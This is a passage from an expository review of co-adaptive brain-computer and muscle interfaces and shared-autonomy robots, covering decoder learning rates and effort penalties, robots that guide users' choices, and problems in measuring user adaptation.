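A University of Washington team led by Amy Orsborn and Sam Burden tested these ideas experimentally and published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, as Gillam (2026) reports in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*. Madduri, the lead author, gives the full methods in the 2024 thesis. Orsborn told Gillam that the study was "perhaps the first to bring game theory" into neural engineering. However, similar work came earlier, including that of Müller and colleagues. Merel, Fox and colleagues (2013), in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*, modelled the encoder and the decoder as separate agents. Their published results were simulations, whereas Madduri tested predictions with people.

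This was the experiment described earlier, in which 14 people used 64 channels of EMG to follow a moving target. Their average age was 23, and none had a known motor disorder. They wore the electrodes on the forearm, over a muscle that extends the wrist. They found various ways to control the cursor: some moved the wrist like a joystick, while others opened and closed a fist, pointed with a finger or waved the hand.

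Each trial lasted five minutes and began with random decoder settings, so the participants initially had little control. The software was meant to update the decoder every 20 seconds, though in practice it did so about every 18. At each update, it fitted new settings to the last 20 seconds of data by minimizing

$$\sum_t \lVert Du_t - g_t \rVert^2 + \lambda_D\lVert D \rVert^2,$$

where the intent label $g_t$ is a velocity towards the target, proportional to the cursor's distance from it. The software then blended the new settings with the old ones, as SmoothBatch does.

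Madduri tested two values each of the learning rate, the effort penalty and the initial settings, which gave eight combinations. Every participant tried all eight in random order, took a five-minute break, and then tried them again.

Tracking improved during the trials, and participants did better after the break than before it. The decoder started afresh in every trial, so it couldn't have carried over any improvement from earlier ones. The participants must have got better at the task, perhaps by finding movements that worked with many decoders.

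### Fast and slow decoders

At each update, the slow decoder kept 75% of its old settings and the fast one kept 25%. After three updates, or about a minute, the original settings therefore had a weight of 42% in the slow decoder and less than 2% in the fast one.

Participants reduced their tracking error more with the slow decoder (p = 0.0001). Madduri also estimated the participants' encoders and found that they changed less during trials with the fast decoder. However, Waggoner points out that the decoder can affect these estimates even if the user doesn't change. With the slow decoder, the encoder and decoder together came closer to the conditions for perfect tracking. Madduri concludes that the fast decoder may have changed too quickly for the participants to match it.

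Madduri also raises a simpler explanation. A slow decoder averages over more data, so random fluctuations in muscle activity affect it less. If the errors in each batch are independent, the typical error in the fast decoder's settings would be about twice as large as in the slow decoder's. The fast decoder would then perform worse even if the user had stopped learning.

The experiment also didn't test the stability limit directly. The formula for that limit assumes gradient steps, but Madduri's software calculated the best decoder for the recent data and moved part of the way towards it. In the one-signal model without noise, a pair that starts near the resting point always settles under this rule if the user doesn't overshoot either. Madduri had also tried three learning rates in pilot experiments. Only the fastest impaired control, and Madduri used it as the fast rate in the main experiment.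 The main result therefore shows that a decoder can be too fast, but gives little idea where the limit is or how it depends on the user.

Experiments with other interfaces give mixed evidence on fast adaptation. Madduri and colleagues cite a study in which people struggled to control an interface driven by body movements when it adapted rapidly. They also note that many of the best adaptive decoders for implanted BCIs are fast. The people who use these decoders are often more experienced and may learn at a different rate from beginners.

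If the right rate depends on the user, software could measure how quickly each person learns and adjust the decoder to match. Annika Pfister, an undergraduate in Burden's laboratory, led an attempt to do this with the forearm interface. Madduri says it is still unclear whether the decoder should adapt faster or slower as the user improves. Faster adaptation might reach good settings sooner, but slower adaptation would give the user more chance to master the current ones.

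### Effort and speed

The high effort penalty was ten times the low one. As described earlier, it shrank the decoder's settings without detectably affecting the improvement in tracking. It also increased the participants' estimated effort (p < 0.05), as the model predicts. The same pattern appeared when Madduri analysed only the trials with the slow decoder.

Performance was similar partly by design, because in pilot work Madduri looked for two penalties that people could cope with and that wouldn't affect tracking error. The experiment therefore shows that a designer can find settings that change the user's effort without visibly changing performance, but not that penalties in general have this effect.

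The rise in effort is also easy to explain without game theory, because people who steer by sight push harder when a device responds less. The game model also predicts how much harder they will push. If nothing else changed, a tenfold increase in the decoder's penalty should multiply $E/D$ by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. Madduri tested the direction of the change rather than this value, and found that the participants' effort changed less than the decoder's settings did.

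Because the participants didn't fully compensate, the cursor moved faster with the low penalty (p < 0.001). The model doesn't include a preference for speed, but the participants seem to have had one. If a decoder becomes 50% more sensitive, the user could reduce their effort by a third and keep the cursor at the same speed, keep the same effort and move the cursor 50% faster, or do a bit of both. Madduri found participants who did each of these. The groups are tentative because Madduri identified them by eye on a plot of 14 people, and they could be parts of a continuous range.

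These differences make it hard to predict how a penalty will affect a particular person. Someone who wants to conserve energy and someone who wants to move quickly may respond to the same change in opposite ways. To predict the response, a designer would need to measure each user's preferences or add speed to the user's cost function. Madduri also mentions recent work on interfaces that steer the pair towards different equilibria by observing the user's actions, without estimating the user's cost function.

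### Where the decoder starts

The one-signal model has a second resting point, at $D = E = -0.98$ when both penalties are 0.04. There, the user's signals and the decoder's settings are both reversed, so the cursor moves exactly as it does at the first point. The decoder's initial settings could determine which of the two points the pair reaches.

Madduri tested this by starting half of the trials with small positive settings and half with small negative ones. Tracking improved about equally with both (p = 0.67). By the last minute, the initial settings had only subtle effects on the decoders and encoders, whereas the model predicts a complete reversal.

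Madduri suggests that people prefer some movements to others, whereas the model penalizes a reversed strategy no more than the original. The form of the signals may also have discouraged reversal. The software measured the strength of muscle activity, which can't fall below zero, so a relaxed muscle has little room to produce a reversed signal. Each trial also had only about 16 updates. If the division of work settles as slowly in people as in the model, a longer trial might have removed some of the remaining differences.

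### Two tasks with one forearm

Designers can penalize more than effort. Li (2026), in *Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning*, studied seven people who had to track a target and make discrete selections at the same time, using signals from the same arm. This setup risks crosstalk, where a signal intended for one task affects the other.

Li added a penalty that encourages the two decoders to use different combinations of signals. Suppose the tracking decoder gives two channels the weights $(1, 0)$ and the selection decoder gives them $(0.6, 0.8)$. Activity in the first channel then moves the cursor and also pushes the selection decoder towards a selection. If the selection decoder's weights change to $(0, 1)$, the two sets of weights are orthogonal, and the user can control the tasks separately. Madduri describes this work as an extension of the game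 and says the aim is for users to learn a separate way of controlling each task.

Li reports that participants could manage both tasks efficiently. The crosstalk penalty helped all seven participants improve, but only at tracking. This may be because orthogonal weights allow separate control but don't make it easy. The user still has to activate one combination of muscles without the other, which may be hard when those muscles usually work together.

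Li also concludes that the decoder's adaptation settings strictly govern how fast users learn. This is a strong claim to base on seven people. Madduri's participants responded to the same change in quite different ways, which suggests a user's preferences also matter.

### Shaping the user on purpose

If decoder settings can change what users do, designers can use them for goals beyond cursor accuracy. Madduri suggests a low decoder penalty for people who need to save energy and a high one for people in rehabilitation who would benefit from using their muscles more. Burden told Gillam that an interface might bring out muscle activity that is hard to produce when instructed.

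This is still a hope, because Madduri's participants were healthy young adults who used each decoder for five minutes at a time, and the experiment didn't test whether they kept using their muscles differently afterwards. Therapists would also need to know how much effort each patient can tolerate. In the one-signal model, the user eventually gives up as the penalty rises, and a person with weak muscles may reach that point early.

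A therapist would usually want to exercise a particular muscle, not just increase overall effort. In a two-muscle version of the model, if the decoder has a higher penalty for one muscle's signal than for the other's, the user and decoder settle on using only the muscle with the lower penalty. To exercise a weak muscle, an engineer would therefore have to keep its penalty below the others and raise all of them together to demand more effort. Real patients probably wouldn't switch so completely, but a high penalty on the weak muscle alone could lead them to use it less.

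Madduri imagines a curriculum in which the decoder changes gradually as the user learns. Animal research offers some support for this, since gradual changes helped monkeys control BCIs that were difficult at first. But sensible ideas for training can fail. Sasha Burckhardt, another member of the Washington team, showed people a live display of their muscle signals before they used the forearm interface, hoping to discourage movements that the electrodes couldn't detect. The display confused them, and they performed worse.

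Applying the method to implanted BCIs raises a more basic problem, because it is unclear what effort means there. A person can feel a tired forearm, but probably not the firing rate of a group of neurons. Madduri suggests that the way neurons fire together may be an important part of the user's cost function. The monkeys' difficulty with outside-manifold decoders fits this idea, since those decoders required new patterns of activity rather than stronger signals. Penalizing the size of the decoder's settings might have little effect on that kind of difficulty.

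The research also has possible consumer uses. Meta Reality Labs Research and the US National Science Foundation funded the study, and Orsborn is a scientific adviser to Meta Reality Labs. Gillam cites the Meta Neural Band, a wristband that uses muscle signals for hands-free control of devices, as an example already on sale. Burden described the team's approach to Gillam as "making devices that adapt to you", but the same method can also get people to adapt to the device. A patient in rehabilitation would presumably have agreed to work harder, but the owner of a wristband might not notice that a software update had made each gesture slightly more tiring.

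## Robots that follow the user and robots that guide the user

A decoder with a high effort penalty can make people work harder, but the device still moves only in response to their signals. In shared autonomy, the machine also moves on its own. Someone who picks up a cup with a robotic arm has to line up the robot's hand with the handle, which can take dozens of small corrections with a joystick or a BCI. If the software can infer early that the person wants the cup, the robot can make most of those corrections itself.

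In shared autonomy, the robot has to infer the user's goal, choose an action and combine it with the user's command. Designers disagree about what the robot should do when it has inferred the user's goal correctly but another goal would be better.

### From commands to goals

Suppose there are two bottles on a table, and the user steers the arm with a joystick. The robot starts with a probability for each bottle and updates it after every command, using Bayes' rule:

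$$P(g \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(u \mid g')\,P(g')},$$

where $g$ is a goal and $u$ is the user's command. Let people who want the left bottle push left 80% of the time, and let people who want the right one push left 30% of the time, perhaps to correct an overshoot. If both bottles are equally likely at first, one push to the left raises the probability of the left bottle to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. A push straight ahead tells the robot nothing if both groups make it equally often.

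The robot then needs an action that makes sense given these probabilities. Javdani and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), and a longer version followed in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017). Their robot doesn't bet everything on the likeliest goal. It works out what each action would cost for every possible goal, then averages the costs:

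$$Q(a) = \sum_g P(g)\,Q_g(a).$$

Suppose moving left has a penalty of 2 if the user wants the left bottle and 6 if they want the right one, while moving forward has a penalty of 3 either way. When the left bottle has a probability of 60%, moving left has an average penalty of 3.6, so the robot moves forward. At 80%, the average falls to 2.8 and the robot moves left. The robot can therefore help before it knows the goal, as long as some action is useful for both bottles.

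Calculating the best action exactly is generally intractable, so the method assumes that all uncertainty about the goal will disappear at the next step. This assumption makes the rest of the task look easier than it is. It also gives the robot no reason to act just to see how the user responds.

### Combining two movements

Dragan and Srinivasa set out a general way to combine the two sets of commands in *A policy blending formalism for shared control* (2013). In the simplest blend, the arm's velocity is a weighted average,

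$$v = (1 - \beta)\,v_{\text{user}} + \beta\,v_{\text{robot}},$$

where $\beta$ is the robot's weight. If the user commands 4 cm per second east, the robot commands 4 cm per second north and $\beta = 0.25$, the result is

$$0.75\,(4, 0) + 0.25\,(0, 4) = (3, 1).$$

The arm moves at 3 cm per second east and 1 cm per second north, about 18° off the user's course. To go due east at the original speed, the user would have to command roughly 5.3 cm per second east and 1.3 south. Users may well learn to do this, just as they learn to correct for a cursor that pulls to one side. But the robot could wrongly infer from the southward command that they want something in the south.

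Averaging two good plans can also produce a bad one. If the user steers left around a vase and the robot steers right, an equal blend drives the arm into it. Giving the robot a small weight reduces this danger, but it also reduces how much the robot helps. *A Hybrid Human-Neurorobotics Approach to Primary Intersubjectivity via Active Inference* describes an experiment in which the person had a weight of 0.9 in positioning a robot's hand. The researchers chose this value by analogy with adults and infants moving together.

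Software can also learn by trial and error when to override someone. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) describes an assistant from Reddy's 2018 work that helped people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. Players had less influence over what the spacecraft did next but more over where it ended up, because a crash would have ended the attempt. An assistant can thus disobey a command to serve the user's goal, which is a smaller step than disregarding the goal itself.

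### When the user picks the worse goal

Nikolaidis (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, points out that the method of Javdani and colleagues assumes the user is always right about the goal. Once the robot has identified which bottle the user wants, it helps them get that bottle. This is a mistake if the bottle is too heavy for the arm, or if the user is about to stack something heavy on something fragile. The robot might also have a much more precise estimate of one bottle's position than of the other's.

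A robot that follows the user still has several advantages. The user may want the heavier bottle because it contains their medicine, a factor the robot doesn't consider when it rates goals. For someone who can't move their arms, being able to choose may also matter more than a slightly safer grasp. And people may stop using a robot that overrules them.

Nikolaidis proposes a compromise in which the robot first moves towards the goal it ranks highest. If the user seems willing to switch, it continues. If the user insists on their own goal, the robot helps with that one instead.

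### Estimating a user's willingness to switch

The model describes each user by their adaptability, $\alpha$, which is the probability that they switch to the robot's way of doing the task after a disagreement. The robot doesn't know $\alpha$, so it starts with a range of possible values and updates their probabilities as the user responds.

Take just two possible values, 0.2 and 0.8, with even odds. A user with $\alpha = 0.8$ refuses to switch 20% of the time, and a user with $\alpha = 0.2$ refuses 80% of the time. After one refusal,

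$$P(\alpha = 0.8) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.2.$$

A second refusal lowers this to $0.04/0.68$, or about 6%. The chance that the user switches at the next disagreement falls from 50% at the start to 32% after one refusal and about 24% after two.

The robot weighs this chance against the penalty for disagreeing with the user. Suppose its preferred goal is worth one point more than the user's, and each disagreement subtracts 0.3 points. A robot that looks only one disagreement ahead would insist at the start and again after the first refusal, because the expected gains, 0.5 and then 0.32 points, are both above 0.3. It would give in after the second refusal. Nikolaidis's robot plans further ahead but makes the same trade-off. Unlike Javdani and colleagues' robot, it can gain from an action that reveals something about the user.

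A refusal is weaker evidence if the user may not have understood which goal the robot was moving toward. An arm moving straight ahead, for example, could be heading for either bottle. A user with $\alpha = 0.8$ who thinks each is equally likely has only a 40% chance of switching to the robot's goal. One refusal then lowers the probability of $\alpha = 0.8$ to 40% rather than 20%. Nikolaidis's model for joystick control includes this correction.

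The model also has to specify how much of the past people take into account. In a pilot study with 30 people, Nikolaidis assumed that participants reacted only to the previous step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching to each other's goal at the same moment, like two pedestrians trying to pass in a narrow street. When the person went back to their original choice, the robot wrongly inferred that they were adaptable. Some participants were strongly dissatisfied. Extending the assumed memory to three steps corrected the inference.

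However, $\alpha$ does not capture why a user refuses, so the robot cannot distinguish a user who has a good reason to prefer the left bottle from one who is merely stubborn.

### Carrying a table through a door

Nikolaidis tested the idea online with a robot called HERB. The analysis covered 69 people who had to turn a table so that they and HERB could carry it out of a room. They clicked buttons to rotate the table and watched the result on video. The table moved only if HERB turned it the same way. HERB preferred to face the door, because its forward sensor then pointed in the direction of travel. Nikolaidis included only people who had first chosen the opposite position, which the instructions encouraged by making it seem closer.

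One group worked with the guiding robot, another with a robot that learned participants' preferences by swapping roles with them, and a third with a robot that never gave way. With the guiding robot, 57% of participants ended up using HERB's preferred position, compared with 26% of those whose robot learned their preference (p = 0.036). Everyone in the third group had to switch to that position to finish the task.

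People rated the guiding robot as more trustworthy than the one that never gave way, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the two groups didn't differ detectably in satisfaction. The guiding robot's trust ratings were also no worse than those of the robot that learned people's preferences, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale.

Some users who switched may have done so because they thought HERB couldn't move any other way, rather than because they thought its way was better. Several adaptable participants thought that it "was programmed to move this way", and some guessed that it "was probably unable to move backwards". The robot's model classifies users who switch as adaptable, whatever their reason.

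Nikolaidis expected people who saw HERB give in to trust it more and so become more willing to follow it later. In a further study, 43 people did the task in two parts. Trust rose among those who had refused to switch, but only 13% of them switched in the second part. Overall, 47% of participants used HERB's preferred position in the first part and 53% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the start, people were more likely to adapt if they trusted the robot more and had less confidence in themselves.

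Another 58 people carried the table and then had to pass HERB in a hallway, where the person and the robot had to take different sides. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% did so again. One explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground". These people had learned to hold out because HERB had yielded. People who had adapted to HERB with the table split evenly in the hallway, so adaptability seems to depend on the task and on what people expect of the robot. The model treats adaptability as fixed throughout a task, and the robot did not keep its earlier estimate between tasks. If a robot and a user spent a year together, the robot would be estimating the user's adaptability while the user estimated how easily the robot gives way.

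### Choosing a bottle with a joystick

The second main experiment used a real robotic arm. Each of the 51 participants steered it with a joystick to clear two bottles from a table, and chose beforehand which bottle to take first. Nikolaidis then made the other bottle the robot's preferred goal. Everyone did the task three times.

Of the 16 people with the guiding robot, 12 directed the arm to the bottle it guided them toward at least once, and 9 (56%) did so in the last trial. Only two of the 17 people whose robot followed their choice ever changed bottles. Only one of the people who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour, so the robot probably caused most of the switching.

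Trust in the guiding robot averaged 3.94 on a five-point scale. This was significantly higher than trust in a robot that always went for its own bottle, and not significantly different from trust in the robot that followed the user. Because the groups were small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of trust.

The guiding robot also scored significantly better on performance than the one that followed the user. But reaching the robot's bottle earned 11 points and reaching the other earned 10, so the score measured only how often trials ended at the robot's bottle. The bottles stood in symmetrical positions, and neither was a better choice. The experiment shows that a robot can change people's choices without an obvious loss of trust, but a robot with a bad goal could do the same. Whether the change helps anyone depends on how the robot's designers decided which choice was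 better.

How often the robot gave in also depended heavily on the penalty for each disagreement, which Nikolaidis set at 0.32. In simulations, the robot always went to its own goal with any smaller penalty, and nearly always followed the user with a penalty of 0.45 or more. Even at 0.32, some simulated users who never adapted ended up at the robot's goal. They had started by moving forward, and by the time the robot inferred that they wouldn't switch, the arm was so close to the robot's goal that it carried on. A real user might not notice this.

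### Asking, explaining and failing on purpose

A robot can also guide people by making requests. Nikolaidis let HERB say things like "Let's rotate the table clockwise", and all the participants in that condition switched to the robot's preferred position, compared with 60% when HERB could only act. Trust was similar in both groups. Requests are also more open, since a person who hears one knows that the robot is aiming for a different position and can refuse.

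Vaguer statements were less effective. HERB told another group, "I think I know the best way of doing the task", but participants didn't believe it. They would have had to trust the robot's judgement without having anything to check.

In another of Nikolaidis's models, the robot guides people by showing them what it can and can't do. The robot knows how well each combination of actions works, and the person learns this gradually. In one table-clearing task, the robot deliberately failed at first so that its partner would learn its limits. Suppose a failure loses two points, the person has a 50% chance of learning from it, and that knowledge adds one point in every later round. The failure is worthwhile if more than four rounds remain. A robot that allowed for this partial learning did significantly better with real partners than one that assumed people learn everything at once.

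A robot that fails deliberately can give the user better information and still leave the choice to them, which answers part of the argument for robots that simply follow the user. But the failure still misleads people who think it was an accident.

### Interfaces that don't need to know the goal

A robot that follows the user and one that guides them both need a list of possible goals. Reddy and colleagues tried to do without one in *First Contact*. Their system knows only what commands the user sends and what happens next, and it looks for an interface in which the two are closely related. It scores an interface by its mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

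$$I = H(x) - H(x \mid s, s'),$$

where $x$ is the command, and $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after it. $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The score is high if the user sends varied commands and an observer could tell from the result which command they had sent.

Suppose someone presses left and right equally often. If the cursor always moves the way they press, the score is 1 bit. If it randomly goes the wrong way 10% of the time, the score falls to 0.53 bits. If its movement has nothing to do with the keys, the score is zero. A cursor that always went the opposite way would also get 1 bit, because its movement would still reveal which key was pressed.

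Reddy and colleagues assume that people send more erratic commands when an interface is confusing. Their score for an interface has two parts. One penalizes commands that are unpredictable in a given situation, but adding the other cancels this penalty. On a keyboard with scrambled letters, each letter still reveals which key the typist pressed, so a confused typist who hits keys at random could get a high score. If the method finds intuitive interfaces, there must be other reasons that at least partly explain why. For example, a confused user may get the cursor stuck at the edge of the screen, where many commands have no effect.

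The score seems to track performance in practice. Reddy and colleagues applied it to 540,000 time steps from earlier studies, in which people typed with their eyes, controlled a simulated robotic arm or played Lunar Lander. The correlation between the score and users' success averaged 0.43 and was positive in four of five settings.

Reddy and colleagues initially found the reverse of what they expected for the 2018 Lunar Lander assistant, as better interfaces got lower scores. The assistant ignored so many commands that they were little help in predicting the spacecraft's next movement. The correlation became positive when the researchers instead compared commands with the end of each attempt. They could tell that this comparison was better because they knew how well the players had done. A designer without that information would have to know in advance how far ahead users were trying to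 control events.

Reddy and colleagues also used the score to train interfaces from scratch. Twelve people used a mouse to move a cursor, and the software rotated the direction of movement by an unknown angle. The software tried up to 30 angles, with ten attempts at each, and used the scores to decide which angle to try next. In under 30 minutes, participants were reaching targets much faster than with random angles. The software usually settled on no rotation or a complete reversal, which people also find fairly easy to learn.

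Participants made only 50 attempts across five random angles, but up to 300 with the adaptive interface. Reddy and colleagues varied the order of the two phases to control for general practice. They didn't compare the method with 300 attempts at one fixed angle, so we can't tell how much participants would have improved by learning a stable mapping.

The harder test had only one participant, Reddy, who played Lunar Lander by changing the distances between his thumb and fingers. After 200 attempts he usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. The interface never mapped a gesture to the left thruster alone, but he worked around this by alternating between firing the left thruster together with the main engine and firing the right thruster.

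### AI copilots for BCIs

Brain signals are often much noisier than joystick input, so people who use BCIs have more to gain from assistance. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a wearable system that Lee and colleagues developed and four people tried. A decoder estimated the user's intended movement from their brain signals and adapted during use. A separate AI copilot inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it.

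*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, reports that healthy participants hit cursor targets at 2.1 times their previous rate, and a paralysed participant at 3.9 times. The paralysed participant also used a robotic arm to pick up and move blocks, and succeeded 93% of the time with the copilot but couldn't complete the task without it.

This is a large practical benefit, but it comes from the user and the copilot together. A copilot that knows where the targets are can turn a few noisy commands into an accurate movement, as in the example with the two bottles, even if the user's signals are no better than before. Guessing what someone wants is much harder in a kitchen than at a table with a few blocks, and the review suggests more research on settings where the system doesn't know the targets.

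Other researchers let the user choose how much to leave to the robot. Douglas and colleagues, in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, study systems in which several people with BCIs coordinate several robots in everyday tasks. They want to help people with limited movement both work together and manage on their own. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, an editorial about this and other work, describes a range of autonomy, from direct neural control of the robot to naming a goal and letting the robot carry it out. According to the editorial, more autonomy can significantly reduce users' workload while preserving accuracy and efficiency.

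However, a user who only names goals gets little practice at steering. Even a user who does steer may learn less with a copilot, because when the cursor reaches the target despite a poor signal, the mistake is harder to notice. The block task shows what one person could do without help at the time of the study, but not whether months of using a copilot would improve or weaken that ability.

The design of one of the eye-typing studies that Reddy and colleagues reanalysed could begin to answer this. Its 12 participants used an ordinary interface, then one that adapted to them, then the ordinary one again. Better typing in the last phase than in the first would suggest that people had learned something that outlasted the assistance, although the extra practice could also explain the improvement.

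### When people let the robot do the work

Rehabilitation aims to improve the patient's own ability, but people tend to reduce their effort when a robot helps them move. Researchers call this slacking. It needn't be deliberate, and it follows from the same balance of error and effort as in the game model.

Suppose a movement requires a total contribution of 1. The patient contributes $p$, the robot contributes $r$, and the patient minimizes

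$$(p + r - 1)^2 + 0.04\,p^2.$$

The patient's best contribution is $p = (1 - r)/1.04$. Without help this is 0.96, and if the robot supplies half the movement it drops to 0.48. The patient always leaves a small error, because removing the last of it isn't worth the effort. If the robot keeps increasing its help until no error remains, the patient keeps relaxing in response, and eventually the robot does everything, although the movement looks nearly perfect throughout.

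A penalty on the robot's help would prevent a complete takeover, just as the decoder's penalty left more of the work to the user in the game model. Some robots already vary their help during a movement. *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* describes one approach that responds to how much the partner disagrees with the robot, and another that responds to how much the partner contributes. In rehabilitation, a robot that helps more when the patient does less makes slacking easy. Withdrawing help instead gives the patient a reason to try, but may leave a weak patient unable to finish.

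The right balance is different for someone whose paralysis is permanent. If a copilot saves them effort every day and they can keep using it, there may be little reason to make them work harder. They would still need a way to control the arm themselves when the copilot doesn't recognize what they want.

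## How to tell whether the user has changed, and in whose favour

A patient who relaxes while a robot finishes the movement has changed, even though the movement looks the same as before. To detect this change, researchers have to measure the user separately from the device, which is difficult in a closed loop. Madduri and colleagues used regression to estimate the encoder $E$ separately for each window of data, within which the decoder stayed fixed. They took changes in $E$ between windows as evidence that the participant had adapted.

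Waggoner objects that these estimates reflect the user and the decoder together. A new decoder moves the cursor differently, so the user sees different errors and the regression uses different data. The estimate could therefore change even if the user responded to every error as before. If this is right, the experiment shows that decoder settings affect the combined system, but doesn't establish that they change the user.

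### What the theorem proves

Waggoner's theorem is that two users who behave differently can produce the same series of estimates. The proof compares a user who always responds with the same matrix, $E^*$, with one whose matrix varies, $E^* + \Delta_t$. In the notation used so far, the second user's changes must satisfy

$$\sum_t u_t z_t^{\mathsf T} = E^* \sum_t z_t z_t^{\mathsf T}$$

within each window. The regression depends only on these two sums, so it gives $E^*$ for both users.

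Putting the second user's signals into this condition reduces it to

$$\sum_t \Delta_t z_t z_t^{\mathsf T} = 0,$$

which means that the changes have to cancel out within the window. Suppose a user has a gain of 1.5 for ten seconds and 0.5 for the next ten, with errors of the same typical size throughout. The estimate for the whole window is 1, the same as for someone with a steady gain of 1. But a user who goes from 1 to 1.5 and stays there can't remain hidden in this way, because the next window gives 1.5.

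A lasting change in the user can go undetected if the task doesn't vary enough. If the target only moves along a diagonal, the horizontal and vertical errors might always be equal. A muscle that stopped responding to the horizontal error and started responding to the vertical one would then produce the same signals as before.

The theorem therefore shows that a real change can go unnoticed. Waggoner's broader argument also needs the reverse, that a user who stays the same can seem to change, and the proof doesn't establish this. For the fixed user in the proof, $u_t = E^*z_t$ at every moment, so the estimate is

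$$\hat E = \Big(\sum_t u_t z_t^{\mathsf T}\Big)\Big(\sum_t z_t z_t^{\mathsf T}\Big)^{-1} = E^*.$$

This holds whatever the decoder does to $z$, as long as $z$ varies enough for the inverse to exist. A false sign of change can appear only if the user is nonlinear, noise feeds back through the loop, or the task varies too little.

### How a steady user can seem to change

Suppose a user's signal equals the error up to a size of 1 and stays at that size for larger errors. Errors of ±0.5 produce signals of ±0.5, so regressing the signal on the error gives a gain of 1. Errors of ±2 produce signals of ±1, which gives a gain of 0.5. If a better decoder reduces the errors from ±2 to ±0.5, the estimated gain doubles, even though the user has followed the same rule throughout.

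Muscles behave somewhat like this, because a contraction has a maximum strength. In the forearm experiment, the estimated encoders changed more with the slow decoder, which also reduced tracking errors more. A user with this kind of limit could produce that pattern without learning anything. The participants' improvement after their break shows that they learned something, but the encoder estimates may not show how much.

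Noise can have a similar effect if it lasts long enough to influence the cursor. Suppose a user's true gain is 1, but a slow, unintended tension in the forearm also pushes the cursor. The user responds to the resulting error until the correction cancels the tension. At that point the error is equal and opposite to the tension, and the recorded signal, which combines the correction and the tension, is zero. If such offsets account for half the variance in the error, the estimated gain is 0.5. A more sensitive decoder might let the cursor catch up with the target sooner, so that the offsets make up three-quarters of the variance. The estimate would then fall to 0.25. Brief, unrelated twitches don't cause this bias, because they come after the error the user is responding to.

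When the task varies too little, many encoders fit the data equally well, and the estimated encoder depends on how the software chooses among them. It often chooses the one with the smallest gains. For example, a muscle might respond only to horizontal error, with a gain of 1. If the vertical error always equals the horizontal error, the software estimates a gain of 0.5 for each. If the vertical error is always twice the horizontal error, it estimates 0.2 for horizontal and 0.4 for vertical, even though the muscle ignores vertical error in both cases.

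Waggoner's warning is therefore reasonable for real people, who are noisy and have limits. How much it undermines a particular experiment depends on how strong these effects are, which we can't work out from the theorem.

### What monkeys learn from an adaptive decoder

*Sensorimotor Perturbations to Study Neural Computations of Motor Learning* (Rajeswaran, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that an adaptive decoder affects what the brain learns. Rajeswaran analysed ten multi-day practice series from Orsborn and colleagues' monkeys, whose decoders adapted from time to time. Because the cursor's path changed a lot during training, the analysis focused on the identity of the eight targets, which stayed the same. For each day, Rajeswaran trained a new classifier to identify the monkey's target from its neural activity, always using 25 trials per target so that days with more trials had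 no advantage.

With practice, the classifier became more accurate when it used the units that drove the cursor (p = 0.006), each a neuron or a small cluster of neurons. It didn't improve detectably when it used units recorded on the same array that didn't drive the cursor (p = 0.13). The driving units were also more informative in the first 200 milliseconds after the signal to move, when the cursor's path could have had little influence. This partly answers Lebedev's objection that apparent tuning depends on the decoder.

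Information about the target also became concentrated in fewer units. Rajeswaran ranked the driving units by how well each one alone identified the target, then added them one by one until the classifier reached 80% of that day's best accuracy. Reaching that threshold consistently took a smaller share of the units late in a series than early (p = 0.001). The effect did not appear when the monkeys moved their arms, so better recordings probably don't explain it.

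The number of units needed did not fall in the monkeys that Ganguly and Carmena trained with fixed decoders. But this comparison relies on two series from different animals that used a different type of decoder. Rajeswaran therefore also simulated the task with a network of 100 units, 12 of which drove the cursor, and trained identical copies with fixed and adaptive decoders. At the end of training, the network with a fixed decoder still needed 11 of the 12 units to reach 80% of its best performance. With an adaptive decoder, a few units came to dominate. Stopping the adaptation early tended to prevent this, and adapting less often reduced it.

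One possible explanation is that the decoder gives more weight to units whose signals are already clear, so the cursor's errors depend mostly on those units, and the brain then refines them further. The decoder would then influence how the monkey learns, but this isn't obviously bad for the monkey, whose control improved. However, if most of the information is in a few units, losing one could impair control more.

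### Do people exaggerate for the decoder?

Khajehnejad and colleagues suggest that speech BCI users may change their timing, exaggerate features that are easy to decode, or switch between attempting to speak and imagining the sounds. This would be a clear case of conformity, because users would be changing how they speak to suit the machine. But it is a conjecture, and it would be hard to test in a system whose language model also improves the output.

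*Stability of motor representations after paralysis* reports a similar measurement, in which the user didn't conform to the decoder. The participant, NS, used a BCI that classified her finger movements. She knew which fingers it tended to confuse, but her neural patterns for those fingers moved no further apart with experience. She is only one person, and she saw only a delayed result after each attempt. Continuous feedback might have given her a better idea of what to change.

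In some training, users deliberately make their signals more distinct. If a prosthetic hand's decoder confuses closing the hand with turning the wrist, a trainer can coach the user to make the two contractions less alike. Wang and colleagues used their "copy" and "new" instructions for a similar purpose with EEG. The user may end up with a slightly odd gesture, but many decoders could recognize it.

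An example shows the difference between clearer signals and a better match to one decoder. Suppose two contractions produce signals with averages of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary between them is 1, but the decoder's is at 2, so it misreads half of the signals from the second contraction. The user could shift both signals up by 1, or move only the second further from the first. The new decoder in the last column has its boundary halfway between the two averages.

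| User's signals | Errors with the old decoder | Errors with a new decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (0 and 2) | 26% | 16% |
| Both shifted (1 and 3) | 16% | 16% |
| Moved apart (0 and 4) | 2% | 2% |

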